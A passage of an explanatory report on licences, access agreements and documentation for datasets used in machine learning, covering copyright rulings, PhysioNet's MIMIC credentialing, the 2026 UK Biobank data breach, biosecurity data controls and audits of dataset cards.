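By late 2026 the courts had only partly settled whether training a model on copyrighted material is lawful. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw. Ross competed with Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, so the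 decision leaves open how courts would treat a developer whose model does not compete with the rights holder's products.

In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs in the training data of Stable Diffusion. According to the judgment, High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and this also ended its database-right claim. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy, but the court held that the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were not, as Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Getty has since taken its copyright case to the Court of Appeal, but the appeal will leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why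 Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. One is whether training in Britain needs permission, since Getty abandoned that claim.

An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion will be little help to a dataset creator who wants to control a diagnostic model, because it concerns what a model produces, and a diagnosis does not reproduce anyone's X-ray.

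### Testing "non-commercial research only"

Suppose the hospital releases its records, including the notes and the pneumonia labels, "for non-commercial research only".

A university that trains a model and publishes the results clearly complies with these terms. In the EU, it might not even need the licence to copy the data for training. But if it later publishes the model's weights under a permissive licence, a company can build on them without accessing the hospital's data. The restriction then applies to the company only if the weights count as an adaptation of the data or the university had agreed to pass the terms on. If the university's own clinic starts using the model to treat patients, that use counts as care rather than research, even if the clinic makes no profit.

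It is harder to tell whether a "non-commercial" licence covers a company that trains a model on a hospital's dataset, publishes a paper and sells nothing, because the term might describe the user or the use. Creative Commons defines it by the use, which must not be primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. The company has a decent argument under that definition, since anyone can read its paper and nobody can buy its model. The hospital would reply that companies pay for research because they expect to gain from it. A licence for "academic use only" would remove most of the doubt by excluding the company. Mahari and colleagues usually group the two kinds of licence together, reasoning that the difference rarely matters to developers, but it determines whether a corporate research laboratory can use the dataset. It would be sensible for the company to ask the hospital in writing.

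A company that sells a model trained on the records has plainly gone beyond the wording, but the hospital's legal options depend partly on which data the company used and where it trained the model. If the company trained in the United States on the notes and labels, the hospital has a fair case, and a stronger one if the hospital sells a competing product, as Thomson Reuters did. If the company used only temperatures and oxygen levels, the copyright claim is weak. If it trained the model abroad and sells it in Britain, the High Court's reasoning suggests the weights are not an infringing copy, so the hospital would have to sue where the training took place. A signed contract would avoid many of these difficulties.

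To enforce the clause, the hospital would also have to discover that someone had breached it. This is difficult because a pneumonia detector trained on its patients' data looks much like one trained on other patients' data, and a company that has ignored the licence is unlikely to name its source. The clause therefore mainly restrains those who want to comply, such as universities and companies whose lawyers check every licence.

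### The case for behavioural-use licences

Banning commercial use is a crude way to prevent harm, since companies can use data well and non-commercial users such as charities can misuse it. Contractor and colleagues propose licences that prohibit specific harmful uses instead. They argue that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and that legislation lags behind technology. Without usable licences, researchers who worry about misuse must either release their work to everyone or withhold it. The creator also knows about specific weaknesses that no general law will cover, such as the weather model's failure outside the north-east.

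Their best argument is that licences can deter forbidden uses even when nobody sues. Large organisations review the licences of the software and tools they use, and will often avoid a forbidden use because litigation is expensive. This is plausible, and it matters most for hospitals, banks and government suppliers, where high-stakes systems tend to run.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of Hugging Face model repositories under Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the main family of licences with behavioural use clauses, rose from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024. That was 24% of all model repositories with a licence. Much of this growth came from a few prominent projects, including Stable Diffusion, and the models derived from them, so many developers may have inherited the licence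 without choosing it. By downloads, RAIL ranked fourth among licence types.

These figures measure adoption and not compliance, and they concern models. Creators have seldom applied such licences to datasets.

McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some restricted health or military use. A user who combines several components may face several lists of restrictions, so the researchers propose standard clauses and a tool that assembles them, with room for additions in fields such as medicine. One of the four adopters they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart.

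### The case against them

Standard wording makes clauses easier to recognise, but not necessarily easier to apply. Contractor and colleagues themselves discuss the licence of JSON, a widely used data format, which requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most users can persuade themselves that they comply. More careful clauses can also be hard to apply in borderline cases. One of the health clauses forbids clinical decisions by an unaccredited system unless, among other exceptions, a medical professional oversees the use. At the walk-in clinic from the previous section, a nurse might glance at the model's result before sending a patient home, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is oversight. The common clause against breaking the law is clearer, but it forbids only what is already illegal.

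Enforcement is the larger problem. The licensor must discover the violation and then pay to pursue it, which an independent developer can hardly do against a large corporation. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest public lists of violations and free legal help. They also point out that a company offering a model over the internet can cut off a customer. The creator of a downloadable dataset cannot cut off access to copies people already have. Where the data consists of facts, or where training is fair use, a developer who has signed nothing may not need the licence, in which case its list of forbidden purposes has little legal force.

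Behavioural-use licences also conflict with open licensing. The Open Source Definition, which sets out what software must allow to count as open source, rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, such as a ban on military use. GPL version 3, a common open-source licence, does not let anyone add restrictions when passing software on, so a developer cannot put a behavioural-use licence on work derived from GPL software. Wikipedia's share-alike terms create a similar problem for datasets that include its text.

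For datasets, the objections are stronger than the arguments in favour. A licence can deter misuse without a lawsuit, but only if users read it and fear the licensor. The users most likely to cause deliberate harm are the least likely to do either.

### Ai2's reversal on Dolma

Ai2 released Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models, under a behavioural-use licence, which it dropped after about eight months. Dolma's first datasheet (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2023) lists the licence as ImpACT for "medium risk" material. Users could train models on Dolma and distribute them, but could not distribute Dolma itself. If they released a model, they had to bind its users to the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement and publish a short report on how they had made the model and what it was for. Ai2 could publicly name anyone who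 broke the use restrictions and did not fix the breach within 30 days.

On 15 April 2024 Ai2 replaced Dolma's licence with ODC-BY, an open data licence that requires little beyond attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways the institute had not expected. Some were investigating what data closed models had trained on, while others were building multilingual models or testing cheaper training methods. Their feedback convinced Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded Dolma could switch to the new terms without downloading it again.

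None of the uses on that list is alarming, which suggests that the old terms were hindering the researchers Ai2 wanted to help. The change may also have helped OLMo, the model Ai2 built with Dolma, meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A commenter in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* thought it now probably did, though Ai2 did not give this as a reason for the change.

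Ai2 had removed personal information and hateful content as far as its tools allowed, but acknowledged that the tools were imperfect. In its announcement, it mentioned no misuse that the old licence had caught or prevented. However, eight months is a short trial, and anyone the licence deterred would have had no reason to tell Ai2.

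## Access agreements for restricted data

A hospital that posts its records online "for non-commercial research only" gives them to strangers who have not agreed to that restriction. Under an access agreement, the hospital releases the data only after a named person has signed, which makes the statement of intended use a contractual condition of access. The hospital also gains a list of users, which gives it a starting point for investigating if the records are offered for sale.

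How much this protects anyone depends on what the data holder checks beforehand and what it can still see afterwards.

### How a researcher gets the MIMIC records

MIMIC is a family of datasets about patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, which holds 377,110 chest X-rays. Researchers get the data through PhysioNet, a medical data platform run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most datasets on PhysioNet are open to anyone, but MIMIC requires "credentialed" access.

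The process starts with an identity check. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, applicants describe themselves and their research, and staff decide whether each applicant has a legitimate interest in the data. MIT requires students and postdoctoral researchers to name their supervisor as a reference. PhysioNet may email the reference, and the application can stall until that person replies.

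Applicants must also take a free online course on research with human data. They register for it as MIT affiliates, even if they work elsewhere, so that PhysioNet can confirm the result with the course provider.

Finally, they sign a data use agreement for the dataset they want. PhysioNet's agreement for MIMIC has ten statements. Users promise not to try to identify any person or institution, not to share access with anyone else, and to keep the data secure. The agreement permits only "lawful use in scientific research". If users publish results, they must also publish their code. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

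Under the ban on sharing, a lecturer with access cannot pass the records to a class, because every student must apply separately. Researchers also cannot print a patient's X-ray or note in a paper as an example without that patient's explicit consent.

The limits on purpose are looser. Applicants state only a general purpose, and the ten statements don't tie them to one project. The statements also don't include the word "non-commercial", although *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), a paper on a dataset made from MIMIC, describes the terms as non-commercial. The only sanction in the statements is that PhysioNet can end the agreement.

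PhysioNet asks users to report any identifying details they find, since removing names from hundreds of thousands of records is never certain to be complete. Johnson and colleagues had 6,900 of the X-rays checked for leftover personal information by reviewers who found none. If those images were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number checked, or about 1 in 2,300. At that rate, the full set would contain about 160 images with identifying text.

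### Sending records to a language model

A researcher who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) treated this as sharing with a third party, which the agreement forbids. PhysioNet suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead, provided users opted out of human review of their data.

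PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) gave users more responsibility for checking outside services, which must not retain the data at all. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models on local computers. It tells anyone who uses a cloud service to confirm that the company won't train on the records or let staff read them, and not to use the service if they can't verify this. PhysioNet says it can't verify this either, and it no longer recommends particular companies. Users who follow the instructions carefully may therefore still have to rely on a company's own statements about what it logs.

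Some researchers do organise their work around these rules. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of test questions about hospital discharge summaries, reports sending all MIMIC text for commercial models through Google and Microsoft cloud services that comply with US health-privacy law, and its creators plan to release the questions under PhysioNet's agreement. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) published its code without any report text, so anyone who wants to repeat the study has to obtain access first. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* withholds even the lists of record numbers that divide the heart recordings into training and test sets, and gives users a recipe for generating the same lists themselves.

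PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks people to treat anything derived from the records, including models, as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) withholds its models trained on MIMIC because such models can memorise and reproduce patients' notes.

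*MIMIC-SR-ICD11* announced a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but in the same passage restricted the dataset to non-commercial research. The restriction was evidently meant to honour PhysioNet's terms, but the licence conflicts with them.

### Access committees and consent codes

PhysioNet's staff mainly assess the person requesting access. A data access committee also assesses the project, including whether it fits what participants agreed to. A dataset can use both kinds of review. According to PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), credentialed users of Bridge2AI-Voice, a collection of voice recordings linked to health information, get only measurements computed from the audio. To get the recordings, in which a speaker might be recognisable, users must apply to an access committee and have their institution sign.

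Committees work slowly, partly because consent forms vary widely in wording. The Data Use Ontology, a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, provides codes for the terms of these forms so that software can compare them. The codes range from general research use to research on a single named disease, and further codes add conditions such as ethics approval.

Suppose participants agreed only to diabetes research. A request to study diabetic eye disease matches their consent code and a request to study the history of human migration doesn't, so a committee can spend its time on requests that fall in between. But the software only compares the code with the applicant's declared purpose, so it can't check whether the applicant will stick to that purpose after receiving the data.

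### Working on data without receiving it

In a secure environment, users analyse the data on the holder's computers and take away only their results. The holder can log what they do and close an account, neither of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

| Design | What the holder checks first | What the user gets | What the holder can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | Identity, training, general purpose | Usually a copy | End access, but not retrieve copies |
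| Access committee | The project and its fit with consent | Often a copy | The same, and refuse later projects |
| Secure environment | Often the same as a committee | Results only | Close accounts and examine logs |

Restricted data is most at risk of leaking when researchers export their results. They need to take out tables, charts and sometimes trained models, and somebody has to make sure that none of these contains a participant's record.

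### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, and it has used all three designs. The Oversight Committee report from UK Biobank (2026) describes how they fitted together. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded data with names and other direct identifiers removed, after their institutions had signed a Material Transfer Agreement. At first they received specific data for a specific question. From 2016–17 UK Biobank also supplied broad datasets for exploratory work, so project approval did less to limit what data a user held.

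An online platform followed in 2021, and in mid-2024 it became the only way for nearly all new projects to access the data. UK Biobank marked its own data files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results, and there was no check on whether a "results" file contained participants' records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Its staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised records for all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data on its research platform and then exported it.

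The hospitals' explanations show a gap in the contract. At one hospital, a postgraduate student used a colleague's login, and at another, a temporary employee used a registered researcher's account. Neither was registered on the project, so neither had gone through the checks on approved researchers. The source of the third listing remains unclear. A screenshot in it matched one hospital's project, but the dataset that hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project elsewhere.

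UK Biobank banned four hospitals and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but its committee acknowledged that the account rests heavily on what the institutions told it. *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, accused UK Biobank of claiming to run a secure environment while letting users download whatever they wanted. That is an overstatement, because UK Biobank had blocked data files in 2024, but the block was weak, since users could get round it by altering a table.

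The older downloads are a larger problem. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their data after their contracts expired. Some researchers have also accidentally posted participants' records alongside analysis code on public sites such as GitHub.

### The changes that followed

The board accepted the committee's nine recommendations, which include a dedicated security team, audits of whether institutions have deleted old downloads, and a check on every file that leaves the platform. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system. The system may also have to check trained models, because the committee thought there was a reasonable prospect that a model trained on participants' records could be prompted to reproduce them.

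Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first, limited manual checking later in the year and automated checking by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and data deletion will regain access. This gives institutions a stronger reason to delete data than a reminder letter does, because those that ignored the duty to delete will now be kept out. It won't influence an institution that no longer needs UK Biobank.

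The Department of Health and Social Care also responded in July with *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets expectations for how organisations make genetic data available to approved users. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws the broader lesson that review before access is not enough, and that holders should keep overseeing data in proportion to the risk for as long as people use it. The listings support this, since all the data traced so far came from approved projects.

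### Do agreements change behaviour?

Access agreements change how some users behave. ECGBench, for example, distributes a recipe instead of a list of record numbers, and gives PhysioNet's agreement as the reason. But examples like this come from people who chose to describe their compliance. There appears to be no public audit of how many MIMIC users send records to services that keep them, and no study that compares similar datasets with and without an agreement.

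A low count of known breaches is weak evidence, because it depends on how hard anyone looks. A data holder that notices only one breach in twenty has about a 60% chance of missing all of the first ten. UK Biobank had paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but the committee's independent risk expert found that none of UK Biobank's controls had picked up the listings. UK Biobank learned of them from a tip-off and might never have found them otherwise.

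The same caution applies to re-identification. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without the participant's help, and it reports this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. That rate covers only cases UK Biobank has learned of, and someone who recognised a neighbour in the data would have little reason to report it. medConfidential argues that knowing a little about a person can be enough to find the rest of their record. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and proposed commissioning research.

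UK Biobank banned four hospitals from using its platform, but it is too early to know whether the bans will deter anyone else.

### Delay and unequal access

PhysioNet normally approves applications in one to two weeks. PhysioNet (2022) warned of waits of up to 45 days when applications surged, and in June 2026 it announced significant delays after staffing changes. A delay of a few weeks matters little to a three-year project but can take up most of a student's summer placement. Applicants without a well-known institution or a responsive supervisor are also at a disadvantage, although PhysioNet charges nothing for access or training.

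When a secure environment closes, all its users can lose access at once. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it stopped analyses midway and emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom faced thesis deadlines. It first told them to expect access again in early May, but in mid-September users were still asking when they could return. Collins offered six-month extensions to all projects. Even before the breach, researchers who work with medical images had objected to the 2024 move to the platform because it lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank had to create exemptions.

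An applicant's ties to a country can now rule out access before anyone reviews the application. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its restricted databases starting 4 April 2025 (*Implementation Update*, 2025). Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the agency also ended ongoing projects, and that Chinese scientists had relied heavily on one of the databases, which covers cancer statistics. In July, PhysioNet blocked some of its datasets for users in or affiliated with the same countries (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). It did so to comply with a Justice Department rule and told researchers that the restriction was not a judgement on their work.

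The UK Biobank case partly supports both sides of the argument over such bans. All three listings were traced to Chinese hospitals, but the researcher who raised the alarm was probably in China too, and a blanket ban excludes honest users along with dishonest ones.

### Proposals to restrict biological data

Access agreements for patient data protect the people described in it. Some biosecurity researchers want similar controls on certain pathogen data because it could help an AI model learn to design dangerous pathogens. In February 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed a system of "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*, and more than 100 researchers endorsed the idea. Most biological data would stay open, but a narrow band of new data would be subject to controls that rise with the risk, from checks on users' identity to secure environments. The Nuclear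 Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has argued for comparable "managed access" to biological AI tools.

Supporters argue that controlling access to data is more reliable than trusting each developer to leave it out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the DNA used to train the model, but outside researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on viral sequences. Sceptics can use the same result to argue against access controls, since those sequences were already public and a new agreement cannot restrict them. The *Science* proposal therefore concentrates on data that scientists have not yet produced.

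The main objection to access agreements is that they slow research, which matters most in an outbreak. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work from it within days. A queue like PhysioNet's would have been very damaging then, so any tiered system would need a fast route for emergencies. Critics also worry about who would control access. GISAID, a database through which laboratories share virus genomes under an access agreement, has faced complaints from scientists who lost access without a clear explanation. Laboratories in poorer countries often collect the samples but could find it hardest to meet the security requirements for using the resulting data.

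## How much documentation gets written, and how accurate it is

Anyone can download most public datasets without approval from an access committee or a signed agreement, so creators have to put what they want users to know on the download page or in a paper that users may never open. On Hugging Face, the download page shows the dataset card. Researchers have counted and read enough of these cards to show how much creators write, but far fewer have checked whether it is accurate.

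### Counting the cards

On 4 July 2022, 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face (28%) had a card with some content, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that by 16 March 2023, 7,433 of 24,065 datasets (31%) had a card with some content, and another 6,578 had an empty card file. The share of datasets with documentation rose slightly between the two counts, but the number without any more than tripled.

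Users were better off than these counts suggest, because most downloads were of a few datasets. In March 2023, 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95%. Many of the undocumented datasets were probably experiments that only the uploader needed.

A card can have some content and still leave out important information. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 cards. Yang and colleagues used a program to look for the standard headings in all 7,433 cards and then in the documentation of datasets on GitHub. The table shows how often each part had any content.

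| Part of the documentation | Hugging Face, 2022 (321 cards, read by hand) | Hugging Face, 2023 (7,433 cards, by program) | GitHub (by program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 68% | 46% | 62% |
| Structure | 67% | 34% | 9% |
| How the dataset was created | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| Considerations for use | 9% | 8% | 2% |
| Additional information, such as licence and citation | 46% | 58% | 62% |

The two teams counted differently, so the fall in the first two rows may not be real. In every column, creators wrote least often about considerations for use. This part of the card covers biases, social impact and other limitations, and comes closest to the datasheet question about unsuitable tasks. If 31% of datasets had a card and 8% of those cards covered limitations, only about one dataset in 40 had any description of its limitations on its own page.

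Basic facts were often missing too. Of the 321 cards, 41% had information about the licence, 18% about the source of the data and 12% about the annotators. Readers of the other 88% could not tell from the card whether a specialist or a billing clerk had supplied the labels.

### Fuller cards and more downloads

Popular datasets have much fuller cards. Yang and colleagues found that 86 of the 100 most-downloaded datasets with cards had content in all five parts, compared with 8% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular group, considerations for use took up only 2.1% of the words, while description and structure took up 70%. (The paper's discussion at one point treats the 2.1% as a share of cards, but it is a share of words.)

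Good documentation may attract users, but a dataset's popularity could also lead to better documentation, because its creator has more reason to write a card and more users might improve it.

Yang and colleagues tried to estimate how a "Usage" section in the card affects a dataset's popularity. The standard template doesn't include this section, but some creators add one, typically to explain how to download and load the data. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to predict a dataset's popularity from the text of its card. They measured popularity as a download rank among datasets created in the same month, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. When they deleted the Usage section from the 567 cards that had one, the average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732.

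The difference of 0.0185 in predicted rank would be a drop of about 19 places in a month with 1,000 new datasets. It doesn't correspond to any particular number of downloads, although the paper calls it a 1.85% decrease in downloads.

No user saw the shortened cards, so the experiment could not show whether shortening a card changes users' decisions. The model had learned what the cards of popular datasets tend to look like, and a card without a Usage part looked less like them. The 567 cards also came from only 52 uploaders, so the result may partly reflect the habits of a few large contributors. Yang and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which researchers would add a Usage part to some cards and compare downloads.

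Such a trial could show whether instructions attract users, but not whether those users choose suitable data. A good warning might even reduce downloads by turning away people whose purpose the data doesn't suit. If the hospital from the earlier sections warns people not to use its records to estimate how common pneumonia is, an epidemiologist may read the warning and choose another dataset.

### What a completeness score measures

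Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, scored the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. The study first appeared in the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so its results are older than its date suggests. The researchers took questions mainly from datasheets and turned them into 39 short fields, such as "Contact of the owner". They gave a field 1 if the information was on the page where people download the data and 0 if it was not, and they left out fields that did not apply. The score is the average:

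completeness = fields with information ÷ fields that apply

If the hospital's page covers 18 of the 39 fields, it scores 18 ÷ 39, or 46%. A weather dataset with 18 answers would score 18 ÷ 34, or 53%, because five of the fields apply only to data about people. Very few of the 100 real datasets scored above 50%.

Creators mostly covered what would help someone start using the data. Of the 100 pages, 95 described tasks that people had already used the data for, and 62 recommended uses. Only two, both on Hugging Face, named a use to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information about whether those people had consented. None of the pages listed corrections.

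The design of the hosting site had a large effect on what was documented. All 25 datasets from OpenML had information about missing values, and none of the 25 from Hugging Face did. A licence was listed for every dataset from OpenML and UC Irvine but for only 48% of those from Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues found that information was usually present where the site's structure called for it. A hosting platform can therefore make documentation more complete just by adding a field to its upload form, although some people will fill a compulsory field with meaningless text.

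The score gives every field the same weight, so omitting pair plots (grids of charts that compare the variables two at a time) lowers a dataset's score as much as omitting all information about consent. None of the 100 datasets had pair plots.

A completeness score also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. If the hospital wrote that radiologists had assigned every pneumonia label, when the labels had come from billing codes, that field would score 1. A blank field would score 0, though it would mislead fewer people. Catching the false answer would require asking the hospital's staff or comparing the labels with the medical records. Rondina and colleagues present completeness only as a first check, before any test of correctness.

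In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) used a stricter scale to score the papers, cards and code pages of 16 datasets, most of them used to test models. They gave 1 for an explicit statement and 2 only if readers could inspect evidence for it, such as a data field or a scoring rule. All 16 datasets got a 2 for where their content came from, but none got a 2 for which people or settings the results should apply to. With a test made from medical exam questions, for example, a reader might learn where the questions came from but not which hospitals the results should apply to. Only nine datasets had any information about annotators.

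### Counts from 2026

The percentages from 2022 and 2023 are out of date because Hugging Face has grown so much since. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500,000 public datasets on the platform, about 20 times as many as in March 2023. Users created more than 32,000 a month in 2025.

Arda and colleagues looked at papers instead of cards. They checked 602 papers that introduce datasets, chosen mainly from those with many downloads, against 30 fields of Croissant, the machine-readable format. The average paper had information for 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% said when the data were collected. People checked the results for 102 papers, and a language model alone produced the rest.

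This looks much better than the 8% of cards that include any considerations for use, but most of the gap probably comes from comparing popular datasets with all datasets. The cards of the most popular datasets in 2023 nearly always covered limitations too. A general limitation is also much easier to write than a warning against a particular use. For example, "The sample may not be representative" counts as a limitation, but it wouldn't keep a walk-in clinic from using a model trained on emergency patients.

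Documentation scores also depend on where researchers look. Rondina and colleagues ignored anything that appeared only in a paper, while Arda and colleagues ignored anything that appeared only on a card. A dataset well documented across the two could therefore score badly in both studies. However, someone who downloads the data without opening the paper has only what is on the dataset's page.

### Documents that do not match the data

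Checking accuracy takes more work than checking completeness because someone has to compare the document with the data. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues cite the example of BookCorpus, a collection of books for training language models. Two outsiders, Bandy and Vincent, wrote a datasheet for it and found copyright problems, duplicates and biases that were missing from the existing documentation.

Accurate documentation can also become outdated. When the hospital corrects the labels of 214 visits in version 1.1, a card that still describes version 1.0 is wrong. McMillan-Major and colleagues, who designed Hugging Face's template, warned in 2021 that out-of-date documentation could cause harm by leading people to rely on inaccurate information. Licence labels on hosting platforms can also be wrong.

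The August 2026 audit *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* compared the documentation with the data for 20 datasets that developers use to train or test models on harmful content. The auditors examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts separately, reading each paper's figures for that language and opening the files where they could. The paper on TukaBench describes 986 items in Hausa, but the release contains 300. The page for NaijaOffens lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist. Both documents would still pass a check for whether they state the number of records.

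The general description of another dataset, UbuntuGuard, covered ten African languages as if they were equal. UbuntuGuard set 70 as the lowest acceptable score for its machine translations, but released Hausa policy documents that scored 66.37 along with Swahili ones that scored 93.30. The paper includes these scores, but someone who read only the general description could not find the problem.

### Kappa and the Kenyan labels

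XTREMESPEECH, the four-country collection with a full data statement, is a more difficult case because its creators took a lot of care. They recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, and they reported and discussed how little their Kenyan annotators agreed. The formula for kappa helps to explain the Kenyan figure of 0.13:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the annotators agreed and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 if they do no better than chance.

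The annotators of XTREMESPEECH had to decide whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. If two annotators each assigned these labels at random to 70%, 20% and 10% of passages, they would both choose "derogatory" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of passages, "exclusionary" for 4% and "dangerous" for 1%, making chance agreement 54%. If two annotators who use the labels in those proportions actually agree on 60% of passages, kappa is (0.60 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.13.

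These proportions are invented, but they show how a dataset can have 60% agreement, which looks acceptable, and still have a very low kappa. A model trained on such labels would have to learn a distinction that the annotators did not share. This matters a great deal if a company uses the model to decide which posts might lead to violence.

The auditors argue that when trained local annotators can't agree, it is probably because a scale designed for comparing several countries doesn't match the distinctions people make in Kenya. This is plausible, since agreement was highest in datasets whose categories came from the language community, such as the Hausa part of AfriHate, which had a kappa of 0.75.

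Readers need to know which version of kappa a figure uses. The AfriHate figure uses a version that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. With three labels, chance agreement is then one in three, and the two annotators in the example would get (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40, for the same labels. Neither version shows that the labels are right, because annotators can agree on a mistake.

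The auditors examined 25 combinations of dataset and language and found annotator agreement reported for that language in only six. Dataset creators can have a good reason not to measure agreement, because it requires at least two people to read each item. In at least one case, the creators wanted to limit annotators' exposure to abusive material.

### Why creators write so little

Many dataset creators have little help with documentation, and users in a Hugging Face study cited by Yang and colleagues found limitations the hardest part of a card to write. In Yang and colleagues' own data, 34% of cards from companies followed the whole template, compared with 16% of cards from individual students and academics. McMillan-Major and colleagues had already warned that standard documentation could make publishing harder for inexperienced or underfunded researchers.

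Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of how practitioners document datasets, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, asked each to answer 51 datasheet questions about a recent dataset on a 15-page form, and then interviewed them again.

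The practitioners thought documentation was useful, but their own was scattered across wikis, slides, newsletters and emails. Several considered code the best documentation, partly because a separate document soon goes out of date. Code shows exactly how someone filled in the hospital's missing oxygen readings, but not why the readings were missing.

One team had already written its own short datasheet because it had once built a model on data of unknown origin. A team member said the data was "useless just because there was no documentation on it". Such experience seems to persuade people better than a general appeal to document data, but it comes too late to help with the first dataset.

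The practitioners did not connect datasheets with responsible AI, meaning development that puts principles such as fairness, safety and privacy first, although advocates usually present them that way. They wanted to know whether the company had approved a dataset for use, and thought less about whether anyone should use it or what could go wrong. For example, a question about demographic groups is supposed to make a dataset's creator think about who might be treated unfairly, but the creator can easily answer it with a list of column names.

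They also had trouble imagining a reader who did not know the data. They were unsure how much detail to give, and when they didn't know an answer, they usually did not ask a colleague. Datasheets suit fixed datasets, but ten of the 14 chose datasets that grow continuously, and some could not tell what counted as "the dataset".

The interviews do not show that datasheets fail. Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating the form, and they gave participants all the questions at once, although Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them at different stages. All but two of the participants worked on data that stayed inside the company, so they had less reason to write for outsiders. But a busy team may well treat a datasheet the same way, as a long form to complete at the end. Answering the questions did not by itself make these practitioners think about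 harm, which is evidence against relying on the form alone to prompt reflection. Heger and colleagues recommend explaining how particular features of a dataset can cause harm and asking directly about them.

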